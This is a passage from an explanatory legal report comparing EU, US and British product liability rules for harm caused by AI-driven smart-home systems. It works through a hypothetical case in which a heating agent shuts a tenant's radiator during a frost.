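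If the tenant can't identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the shop or other distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does not do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

These rules suit physical goods better than software. An app that customers download directly from an American developer needs no warehouse and may have no importer, so an injured person may have no company in the EU to sue.

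### How long a maker stays responsible

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect lies in software, updates or related services within its control, or in a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. The hub vendor can change its agent at any time, so it can't escape liability by proving that the agent was safe when the landlord bought the hub. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, and a maker should not be liable for an owner's failure to install one.

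Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, even if the maker is still updating it. Only a substantial modification restarts the period. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. Within that time, the tenant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and the identity of a liable company. If the tenant reasonably blamed the boiler, the three years would not have started, but the ten-year period would keep running.

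### How a judge decides whether a product is defective

The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Judges consider how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any applicable safety rules. Listing dangers in a manual does not make an unsafe product safe. But a later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so the vendor can correct its rule about silent sensors straight away without conceding the case.

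Judges must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the agent to make that particular decision.

Judges must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products on the one in question when people use them together, and the recitals give a smart home system as an example. This rule is probably the most useful one for the tenant, because the fault in the flat may lie in how the devices work together. The hub vendor should expect that sensors will sometimes stop sending data, and the valve maker should expect that a hub will one day send the wrong command in winter.

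The valve maker could reply that a valve is meant to carry out commands, and that the hub should enforce the minimum temperature. It could also argue that ordinary frost protection would not have opened the valve. Many radiator valves have this feature, but it typically opens them at around 7 °C to protect the pipes, and the flat fell only to 9 °C. The tenant's expert would have to show that people are entitled to expect a minimum that protects them as well as the pipes, at least in a valve sold for automatic heating in rented homes.

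### Court-ordered disclosure

The rights of access described earlier, such as those under the Data Act, do not require a lawsuit. Article 9 adds a way to get records from a company the tenant is already suing.

1. The tenant brings a claim and presents enough facts and evidence to make it plausible. The hospital's diagnosis, the 9 °C reading and the hub's record of the valve closing would probably be enough.
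2. The tenant asks the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that is at its disposal, such as the agent's inputs and the rule on silent sensors.
3. The judge limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, which rules out a general search through the vendor's files.
4. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the judge can protect them, for instance by allowing only a few people to see the documents or accepting redacted copies.
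5. The judge can require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate.

The last step matters with machine logs because a file of numeric codes is useless to a tenant without the key. The recitals also cover documents that a company has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. The firm also warns companies that messages with their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so a court might order companies to disclose them.

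Both claimants and defendants can request disclosure. A vendor that shows why it needs the evidence can ask for the tenant's phone records, which would reveal whether the tenant had switched off location sharing.

Article 9 covers only evidence held by the parties to the case. Whether a court can order disclosure from other companies, or before a lawsuit starts, depends on national law. If the tenant sues only the vendor, the tenant may be unable to get the model company's records, apart from any copies the vendor has.

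### The presumptions

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A presumption makes this easier, because the court accepts a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
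- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The third ground is weaker in the tenant's case than it looks, because the vendor could argue that every part worked as its designers intended. Under the first ground, the vendor must either disclose the rule that treats silence as an empty room, which gives the tenant the best evidence in the case, or refuse and have the court presume that the product is defective.

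Once the tenant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Hypothermia is consistent with a heating system that shuts off in a frost. The vendor could try to rebut the presumption with medical evidence that a fall or an illness came first. Courts may also have to decide whether a presumed defect counts as "established" for this purpose.

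Article 10(4) also helps claimants in complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure in proving the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whatever the claimant cannot prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that the difficulty exists.

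The terms "excessive difficulties" and "likely" are vague, and industry wants narrower rules. The German industry federation BDI argues in its entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2026) that the reform shifts the balance against industry and risks abusive claims. It asks for a restrictive interpretation and stronger protection of trade secrets. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive*. Companies have reason to worry about inconsistency between countries, since Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test. The fear of abusive claims is less convincing, because a claimant needs a plausible case to get disclosure and a likely one to use Article 10(4), and the defendant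 can rebut every presumption.

### What a missing or unreadable log does to each side

The result depends on why the log is missing.

| What happened to the log | Effect on the tenant | Effect on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has it but withholds it | Gains a presumption of defect | Must prove that the product was safe |
| The vendor has it, but outsiders can't read it | Can ask the court to order an understandable version | Must explain it if the cost is proportionate, and risks a presumption of defect if it refuses |
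| The law required the product to keep a log, but it can't | Gains a presumption of defect if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm | Must prove safety without data |
| No law required a log, and the product never made one | Gets no automatic presumption and has to rely on Article 10(4) | Has broken no disclosure duty, but may have nothing to rebut the tenant's case with |
| The vendor deleted it before the claim | Depends on national rules about lost evidence, or on Article 10(4) | May face a national penalty |

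The third row includes the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, though the heating in a single flat probably doesn't count as high-risk. The fourth row is the weak point of the liability system, because a company can disclose only what it has. A vendor that never recorded the agent's inputs has none to disclose, and may even be better off than one that kept careful records of a bad decision.

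The advantage is smaller than it seems, though. The tenant can use the hub's log to show that the vendor's own system marked the sensor as silent 15 seconds before the command went out. If the judge accepts that this makes a defect likely, the vendor has to disprove it without any record of what the agent received. Even if the agent's decision was sound, the vendor would lose a case it could have won with such a record.

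Proving that a record exists can also be difficult, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* found with Tesla's collision snapshot. A European claimant who can't prove this will find it hard to argue that the defendant is withholding the record.

### Several companies, attackers and other defences

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the tenant can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others under national law. A small software firm and a manufacturer that uses its code may agree by contract that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the firm, but this doesn't affect the tenant's claim.

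Under Article 13, a third party's behaviour does not reduce what a liable company owes. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only part of the compensation because the driver was also at fault. A European court that found the car defective could not reduce the victims' claim against Tesla for that reason.

The same rule applies to attackers. If an intruder closed the valve through a security weakness that made the hub defective, the vendor would owe full compensation. The attack alone would not make the hub defective if it was as secure as people are entitled to expect, so proving that the hub met that standard would help the vendor more than proving that someone broke in.

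A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance by carelessly ignoring an update that would have prevented the damage. The vendor might try this argument with the tenant's phone, but it is weak because there was no warning.

The defendant has to prove any defence. It can show that compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the defendant's control. The second is the development risk defence, and countries can restrict it. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith. This defence would not help the hub vendor anywhere, since engineers have long known that sensors fail. The vendor can't rely on the app's terms of service either, because a contract cannot limit or exclude this liability.

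### Losses that the Directive covers

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers only death and physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person does not use for work. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for professional purposes. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. National law decides whether the tenant also receives compensation for pain and suffering.

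People cannot claim under this law for financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may cover these harms. The tenant could claim for treatment and lost income, but not for the system's recording of when they were at home. If police in Europe handcuffed a pupil because of a false gun alert, the pupil could claim for diagnosed trauma but not for the humiliation or for racial bias in the software.

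### Exposure of the five parties

| Party | Position under the Directive | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and app vendor | Manufacturer of the hub, app and agent | High | It wrote the rule on silent sensors, still controls the agent and answers for the rented model |
| Valve maker | Manufacturer of the valve | Moderate | It sold a valve for automatic heating without a minimum temperature |
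| Model company | Manufacturer of a component | Depends on the agent's input | It has a defence if the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect |
| Sensor maker | Manufacturer of the sensor | Low to moderate | Batteries run out, but a sensor that fails early or gives no warning may be defective |
| Landlord | Usually neither manufacturer nor importer | Low | It bought and installed finished products |

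The model company's defence depends on the record the vendor has not yet produced. If the vendor's code misreported the silent sensor to the model, the model company can blame the vendor's design. If the model made the error, the company's defence is weaker, though the vendor's instructions may still have encouraged the mistake.

The landlord would be more exposed to liability if it had rebranded or substantially rebuilt the system. A lawyer might also argue that renting out a flat containing the equipment makes the landlord a distributor, but the landlord could avoid that liability by passing on the supplier's name from the invoice. Its main risk comes from tenancy law and ordinary negligence, which the Directive leaves to each country. The tenant might well bring both kinds of claim together.

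### The presumptions and the problem of whom to sue

The recitals present disclosure and the presumptions as a remedy for the imbalance of information between manufacturers and injured people, but both depend on having a defendant. The tenant must choose a company to sue, and in many countries risk paying its legal costs if the claim fails, before Article 9 gives them access to any files.

The Directive partly meets this objection. A company whose name is on the box counts as the manufacturer, a distributor that can't name a supplier becomes liable, and joint liability means that the claimant needs only one solvent defendant. The tenant doesn't need to identify the model company, because the hub vendor is liable for the model. Similarly, the pedestrian in Norval and colleagues' invented accident could sue the carmaker without finding the mapping company whose faulty update darkened the street.

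This works only if the tenant can link the harm to a particular defective product. When separate companies make the hub and the valve, and neither controls the other's product, each can argue that its own was safe. A cautious lawyer would sue both, but that doubles the risk of paying costs. The presumptions lower the standard of proof for people who already know roughly what happened, so they don't help a tenant who thinks the boiler broke and never looks for a defendant.

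The Directive's presumptions also do little for accountability. The Directive leaves further penalties for withholding evidence to national law. Where those penalties are weak, a vendor with damaging files might accept the presumption of defect, pay the tenant and keep the files secret. The tenant would be compensated without getting an explanation, and the same rule could still be running in other homes.

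### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to identify defendants. It dealt with claims based on fault, so it would also have applied to organisations that use AI carelessly, such as landlords or schools. If companies had refused a request for evidence about a high-risk AI system, a court could have ordered them to disclose or preserve it before a lawsuit began. The order could also have covered companies the claimant was not suing.

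The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. Once a claimant had proved that a company broke a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the judge found causation excessively difficult to prove. The system in the cold flat was probably not high-risk, so the tenant might have gained the presumption against the landlord or vendor, but not the early disclosure they needed most.

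The Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so on 6 October. Two months later, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Supporters of withdrawal thought the EU already had enough new law. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* quotes a draft opinion by Kosma Złotowski that called the proposal "premature and unnecessary" before the AI Act and the new product liability rules had taken effect. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave businesses with 27 different national systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability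 directive*. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found both the proposal and the new product liability rules inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

The argument resumed in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 and divided the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and that AI companies should be held responsible for harm as the charger's maker is. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a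 Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the package that trimmed the AI Act, replied that the Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

Van Sparrentak's comparison understates what the EU has already done. From 9 December, a company whose defective AI product injures someone will be liable on much the same terms as the maker of the charger. Her case is stronger for harm during testing, before the product is on the market, and for harm the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination or an organisation's careless use of a sound product. Kokalari's answer does not deal with those cases either, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. Złotowski's argument for waiting is better, since no court has yet applied the new presumptions to an AI system. But the wait could be long,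 because the new rules do not cover products already on the market.

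## Bring or defend a claim in the United States and Britain

Neither American nor British law has a close equivalent of the new European presumptions. In the United States, each state has its own product liability rules, so the tenant's chances would depend partly on where the flat was. Britain still relies on a 1987 statute that Parliament passed to implement the old European directive.

### Three kinds of defect, and negligence

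Most American states recognise three kinds of product defect. The first two definitions below come from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, as quoted in the federal appeals ruling *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026).

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A motion sensor with a badly soldered battery contact would qualify.
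- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. The hub vendor may have told nobody that its system treats a dead sensor as an empty room.

A design claim suits the tenant best because the obvious alternative, keeping the heating on whenever a sensor stops sending data, would probably take only a few lines of code. Some US states also let a jury consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

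Courts call all this strict liability, but liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. When a jury decides whether a safer design was reasonable, it applies a test close to the one for negligence, which is whether the defendant took reasonable care. An injured person can also bring a negligence claim against someone who sells nothing, such as a landlord or a school, or against a supplier they have never dealt with. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a ruling that Accenture, Marriott's IT provider, owed the hotel chain's customers its own duty to prevent a data breach.

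### Whether software is a product

Software built into a physical product usually counts as part of it, and the jury in *Benavides* considered Autopilot as part of the car. Software that a company runs on its own servers is harder to classify. Software sold as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products have, according to *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026).

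US rulings differ on whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm advising New Jersey judges on bail was not a product under that state's law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

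It should help people harmed by ambient systems. An agent that closes a valve expresses no ideas, and it affects the flat as physically as a faulty thermostat would. But a state court could still decide that the vendor supplied a service, and the tenant would then have to prove negligence.

### The malfunction doctrine and the exploding Mustang

An injured person normally has to identify a specific defect, but the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the failure itself. Under Florida's version, the Cassisi inference, the jury can usually infer that a product was defective when sold if it malfunctioned in normal use and injured someone. The inference comes from a 1981 case about a clothes dryer.

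Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026) describes the doctrine's most expensive recent use. Robert Hetsler had recently bought a 2016 Ford Mustang that another company, Roush, had fitted with a supercharger. The car exploded in 2017, burning much of his body, and he lost his hands. He first said he had been asleep in the parked car with the engine idling, and later that he had been driving. Experts never established the cause, although one theory was that leaking brake fluid had ignited. Ford's lawyers suggested at one point that Hetsler had been smoking.

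A jury awarded $103 million in 2024. Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal upheld the award in November 2025 without giving reasons, and Ford asked for a written opinion so it could take the case further. The court issued one on 31 July 2026, criticising Ford for "glossing over the record" and for offering no standard by which to limit the inference. It held only that Ford had failed to show an error and did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to apply the inference, so the ruling leaves the doctrine intact in Florida without extending it.

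The doctrine would help someone hurt by an ambient system when one product plainly fails and nobody can find out why, as when a smart lock traps a person inside during a fire. Ford argued that the inference should apply only to products that run by themselves, such as washing machines, but even that narrow version would cover automatic heating.

It would help the tenant less, because the vendor could again argue that every part worked as designed. The tenant could reply that heating that shuts off in a frost with someone at home has failed at its only function. Even if the jury agreed, it would still have to decide whose product was defective, since the sensor, hub and valve come from three companies. A claimant must show that the most likely cause was a defect for which the maker being sued is responsible.

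#### When the recorder saves nothing

*Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (2025), decided a month after the Florida opinion, limits the doctrine in a way that affects cases with missing logs. Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason on a road in the US Virgin Islands in 2016 and made her crash. The car's restraint control module should have recorded the event. The District Court of the Virgin Islands explained that such data normally settles the dispute by showing whether the airbags fired before the impact or because of it. This module had recorded nothing, and nobody could explain why.

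Coates argued that this was as bad for her as losing the car. Porter and the two other appeals judges disagreed, because the doctrine exists for people who can't examine the product, and she still had the car and the module. Her own expert had recommended taking the module apart and testing a front sensor, but nobody had done either. The judges added that she would have lost anyway, because the car had been through 14 years, three owners and several repairs, and a fault could easily have developed after the sale.

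The ruling only predicts what the Virgin Islands' highest court would say, and courts elsewhere are split. It is still a warning that an empty log does not excuse a claimant from testing the hardware. The tenant might have a better argument than Coates, because the crucial part may be a version of the agent that the vendor has since replaced. If the tenant asked the vendor to preserve that version and the vendor did not, the product is lost through no fault of the tenant.

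Another reason for caution, according to Porter, is that a maker no longer controls a product after selling it. But a vendor still controls an agent that runs in its cloud, so the tenant could also try *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). This older doctrine lets a jury infer negligence when something under the defendant's control causes an accident that normally wouldn't happen without carelessness. It dates from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

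### How juries divide fault

American juries usually assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and states differ on how much a claimant can collect from each one. Suppose a jury values the tenant's losses at $1 million and assigns 50% to the hub vendor, 25% to the valve maker, 15% to the model company and 10% to the landlord. In a state with full joint liability, the tenant can collect the whole sum from the vendor. In Florida, the vendor owes $500,000 and the tenant must collect the rest from the other three. Many states fall between the two, for example by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its own share of the fault is above a certain level.

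Florida juries can also assign a share of the fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit. In this example, a tenant who sued only the vendor would recover only half the damages, and the vendor's lawyers would have a strong reason to blame companies that were not there to defend themselves. A full list of the companies involved is therefore more useful in Florida than in Europe, where suing one solvent defendant is enough to recover the full amount.

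The injured person's own fault usually reduces the award, and in many states it ends the claim if it reaches about half of the total fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, almost any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim. If the flat were in Maryland and the jury blamed the tenant even slightly for letting the phone battery run down, the negligence claim against the landlord could fail. A strict product liability claim would survive.

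### Makers of sound components

The maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective. If the component is sound, the maker is liable under the Restatement only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration created the defect. For example, a company that only sells a sound motor to a lift manufacturer is not liable for a defect in the lift.

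The valve maker would rely on this rule. The tenant would answer that a valve for automatic heating is defective in itself if it can stay shut in a frost, and a jury could accept that. The model company has a stronger position if it only rented out a general-purpose model. Its position would weaken if its engineers had helped the vendor write the prompt or test the agent in homes. IAPP also mentions a "contract specification defense" for software suppliers whose customers specified the faulty feature, and advises them to document what the customer asked for. Those documents would show a court who wrote the rule about silent sensors.

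The rule makes sense for standard parts, since a motor maker can't check every machine that uses its motors. It fits ambient systems less well, because sound parts can still be dangerous in combination.

### Online sellers and arbitration terms

Shops that sell a defective product are strictly liable in many states, even if they did nothing wrong. Courts disagree about whether this includes online marketplaces. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site. The Texas Supreme Court decided the opposite in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. It reasoned that Amazon was not the seller because it had never owned the remote. Cheap sensors and hubs often come from overseas companies that are hard to sue, so a victim in a state like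 Texas may have no one to hold liable in practice.

Many terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and American courts generally enforce these clauses. Arbitration has no jury, and its hearings and documents usually stay private, so other victims may never learn what the vendor's files contained.

Such terms normally bind only people who agreed to them, although courts sometimes extend them to others who benefited from the contract. A visitor to the flat or a pupil under a school camera should therefore be free to sue. The tenant may not be, because they may have accepted such terms in the phone app. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's claim against Uber over a car crash to arbitration because someone had accepted Uber's terms on the wife's phone. The couple said their daughter had accepted them while ordering food.

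### American bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, is the federal bill most relevant to ambient systems. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds on which developers would be liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill also covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and restricts unfair liability waivers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that people would have four years to sue, including over harm that happened before the law passed, which the firm thinks may be unfair to companies.

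The bill would settle whether the heating agent is a product. It would override only state laws that conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The Senate's effort in autumn 2026 has mostly concerned larger dangers. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators were debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for federal courts. They considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters,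 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrides only AI statutes, injured people could still bring ordinary state negligence and product claims, but a broader clause might remove those claims.

On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a separate bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would apply if an intruder's agent had closed the valve, but not if the vendor's own agent had. Around the same time, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

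The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed a commitment to safety values on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment doesn't give an injured person grounds to sue.

States have moved faster. By Leake & Andersson's count, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Most have little to do with compensation, but California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or fault in other ways. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for developers when their models injure people who were not using them, a group that includes many victims of ambient systems.

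### Britain's 1987 Act and the proposed replacement

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 uses the same basic test of a defect as the European rules and the same time limits of three and ten years, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. But they must prove the defect and that it caused the damage, without the benefit of any presumptions. Component makers have a defence if the defect was due entirely to the design of the finished product.

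Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products. The valve clearly qualifies, and the software inside it probably does too, as part of the valve. An agent in the cloud probably doesn't qualify by itself. The tenant could argue that the hub is a physical product and is defective because the service it depends on makes unsafe decisions, but little case law supports that argument. It would be safer to add a negligence claim against the vendor, which requires proving that a careful company would have treated silent sensors differently.

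The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, began a review in July 2025. Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose". In October 2026 Law Commission's *Product liability* page set out its provisional proposals, which resemble the new European rules:

- Software and AI systems would be products, including those a customer downloads.
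- Online marketplaces and fulfilment companies could be liable.
- Courts could presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty.
- The time limits after a substantial modification, and for slow-developing injuries, would follow Europe's.

"Exceptional" difficulty sounds harder to show than the European test of "excessive" difficulty, although much will depend on the drafting. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so the 1987 Act would almost certainly still apply to events on a cold night in January 2028.

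### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the machine had been operating properly. Parliament then repealed that section, and the common law presumption applied instead.

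Post Office prosecutors then used this presumption against subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches, when the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their accounts. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). To rebut the presumption, defendants needed evidence of faults in a system they could not inspect. In December 2019, the High Court found in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. Parliament quashed many of the convictions by statute in 2024.

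AI makes the presumption harder to defend. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that the presumption is out of date for systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a system can work exactly as its makers intended and still be wrong about a particular person, as the agent in the flat may have been.

The government called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a requirement that the court be reasonably satisfied that challenged computer evidence is reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after ministers engaged with her concerns. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He thought that might be right, but complained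 that it would leave the presumption in place. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, so reform now depends on those rules and on how prosecutors apply them.

The main objection to abolishing the presumption is that nearly every prosecution uses some computer evidence, so proving that each phone and till worked could cause long delays. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron raised a harder problem in the same Hansard debate when she asked how someone accused because of a computer error can show the error without access to the system. A right to the relevant logs would help that person more than changing the burden of proof alone.

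The tenant's claim would be civil, and according to Mayer Brown, no presumption replaced the equivalent civil rule when Parliament repealed it in 1995. A civil judge may still accept a log that nobody challenges, so the tenant's expert should explicitly challenge the accuracy of the hub's clock.

### Whether AI companies should be strictly liable

Some lawyers want AI developers to pay for harm even when nobody can prove a defect or carelessness. American courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *‘Strict liability’* (Desai, 2026) proposes treating AI the same way, which would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI. At the hearing that Roll Call covered, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, likewise urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The economist Steven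 Shavell argued in 1980 that under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries out, because the public bears the remaining harm. Strict liability gives the company a reason to limit the activity by making it pay for that harm too.

The comparison with explosives does not suit every AI system. Courts generally call an activity abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and remains seriously risky despite reasonable care. Automatic heating is common, and setting a minimum temperature makes it reasonably safe. The comparison is stronger for experimental agents with wide control over buildings or vehicles.

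The objection about innovation is that companies would abandon useful products or leave the market to foreign rivals. Several Republican senators at the hearing warned about falling behind China, though they were discussing regulation generally. Makers of ordinary goods have worked under strict liability since the 1960s and have kept inventing, and an injury has a cost whoever pays for it. A better version of the objection is that a company may have to pay for all the harm its product causes but receive only part of the benefit. If smart heating cuts emissions for everyone and the vendor pays for every mistake, vendors may supply too little of it.

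Insurers worry about rare events that cause many losses at once. A faulty update could close valves in 50,000 flats on the same night, and insurers have little claims history to help them set prices. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But negligence claims need insurance too, so keeping the present law does not remove the problem. Legislators could cap liability or require insurance. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the motor insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. This model is promising for homes but has little record in practice.

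A developer can foresee that its agent will sometimes be wrong, even without knowing how, and can limit what the agent is able to do, for example with a minimum temperature. Making the developer pay can therefore improve safety, despite the last objection, which is that a company can't prevent behaviour it could not foresee. For harm that no available precaution could have prevented, strict liability is a form of insurance, which a public fund might provide more cheaply.

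On balance, the case for strict liability is strongest where the victim never chose the system and had no chance to inspect it. But strict liability also weakens accountability, because a claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to demand the files that would reveal it. Claimants would also still need the audit trail to show which company's system caused the harm.

### The heating case in three legal systems

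| Question | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cloud agent a product? | Yes | Unsettled | Probably not by itself |
| What helps the tenant prove a defect? | Presumptions | Sometimes the malfunction doctrine | No presumption |
| Can the tenant get records before suing? | Depends on the country | Rarely by court order | Sometimes by court order in England |
| Can the tenant collect everything from one liable company? | Yes | In some states | Usually |
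| Can the app's terms keep the tenant out of court? | They can't exclude this liability | Possibly, through arbitration | They can't exclude liability for injury caused by negligence or a defective product |

The American case would depend on the vendor's rule about silent sensors and the safer alternative. The tenant's lawyers could demand the design documents and earlier complaints, and subpoena the model company even without suing it. If the files showed that the vendor had ignored similar incidents, a jury might add punitive damages, so an American award could be far larger than a European one. The tenant could also receive nothing, for instance if an arbitrator accepted that the vendor's design was reasonable.

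In Britain, the valve maker would face the clearest strict liability claim and the hub vendor would face a negligence claim, whereas in Europe the vendor is the easiest to sue. English courts can also order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer, a remedy the European directive leaves to national law. Such an order could help a tenant who has found the hub but not the business behind the agent.

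The missing record of the agent's input would also have different legal effects in each place. A European court could presume a defect if the vendor withheld the record. An American jury could find the rule defective without seeing the input, but would still have to infer that the rule caused the valve to close. A British judge would have the same gap in the evidence and could draw an unfavourable inference from the vendor's silence, but would not have to.

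The landlord might be in more trouble in New York than under the European directive. The city requires landlords to keep homes at 62°F (about 17°C) or above on winter nights, so a flat at 9°C would break the rule no matter who made the valve.

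## Check what the law and technical standards already require to be recorded

The hub vendor has not produced a record of what the agent received before it closed the valve at 22:14. Whether this counts against the vendor depends partly on whether any law required such a record, because breaking a logging duty could lead to a presumption under European law that the product was defective. Logging duties vary widely between industries. American regulators specify how many times a second an airliner must record its vertical acceleration, but no regulator has set comparable requirements for a heating agent.

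### Logging under the EU AI Act

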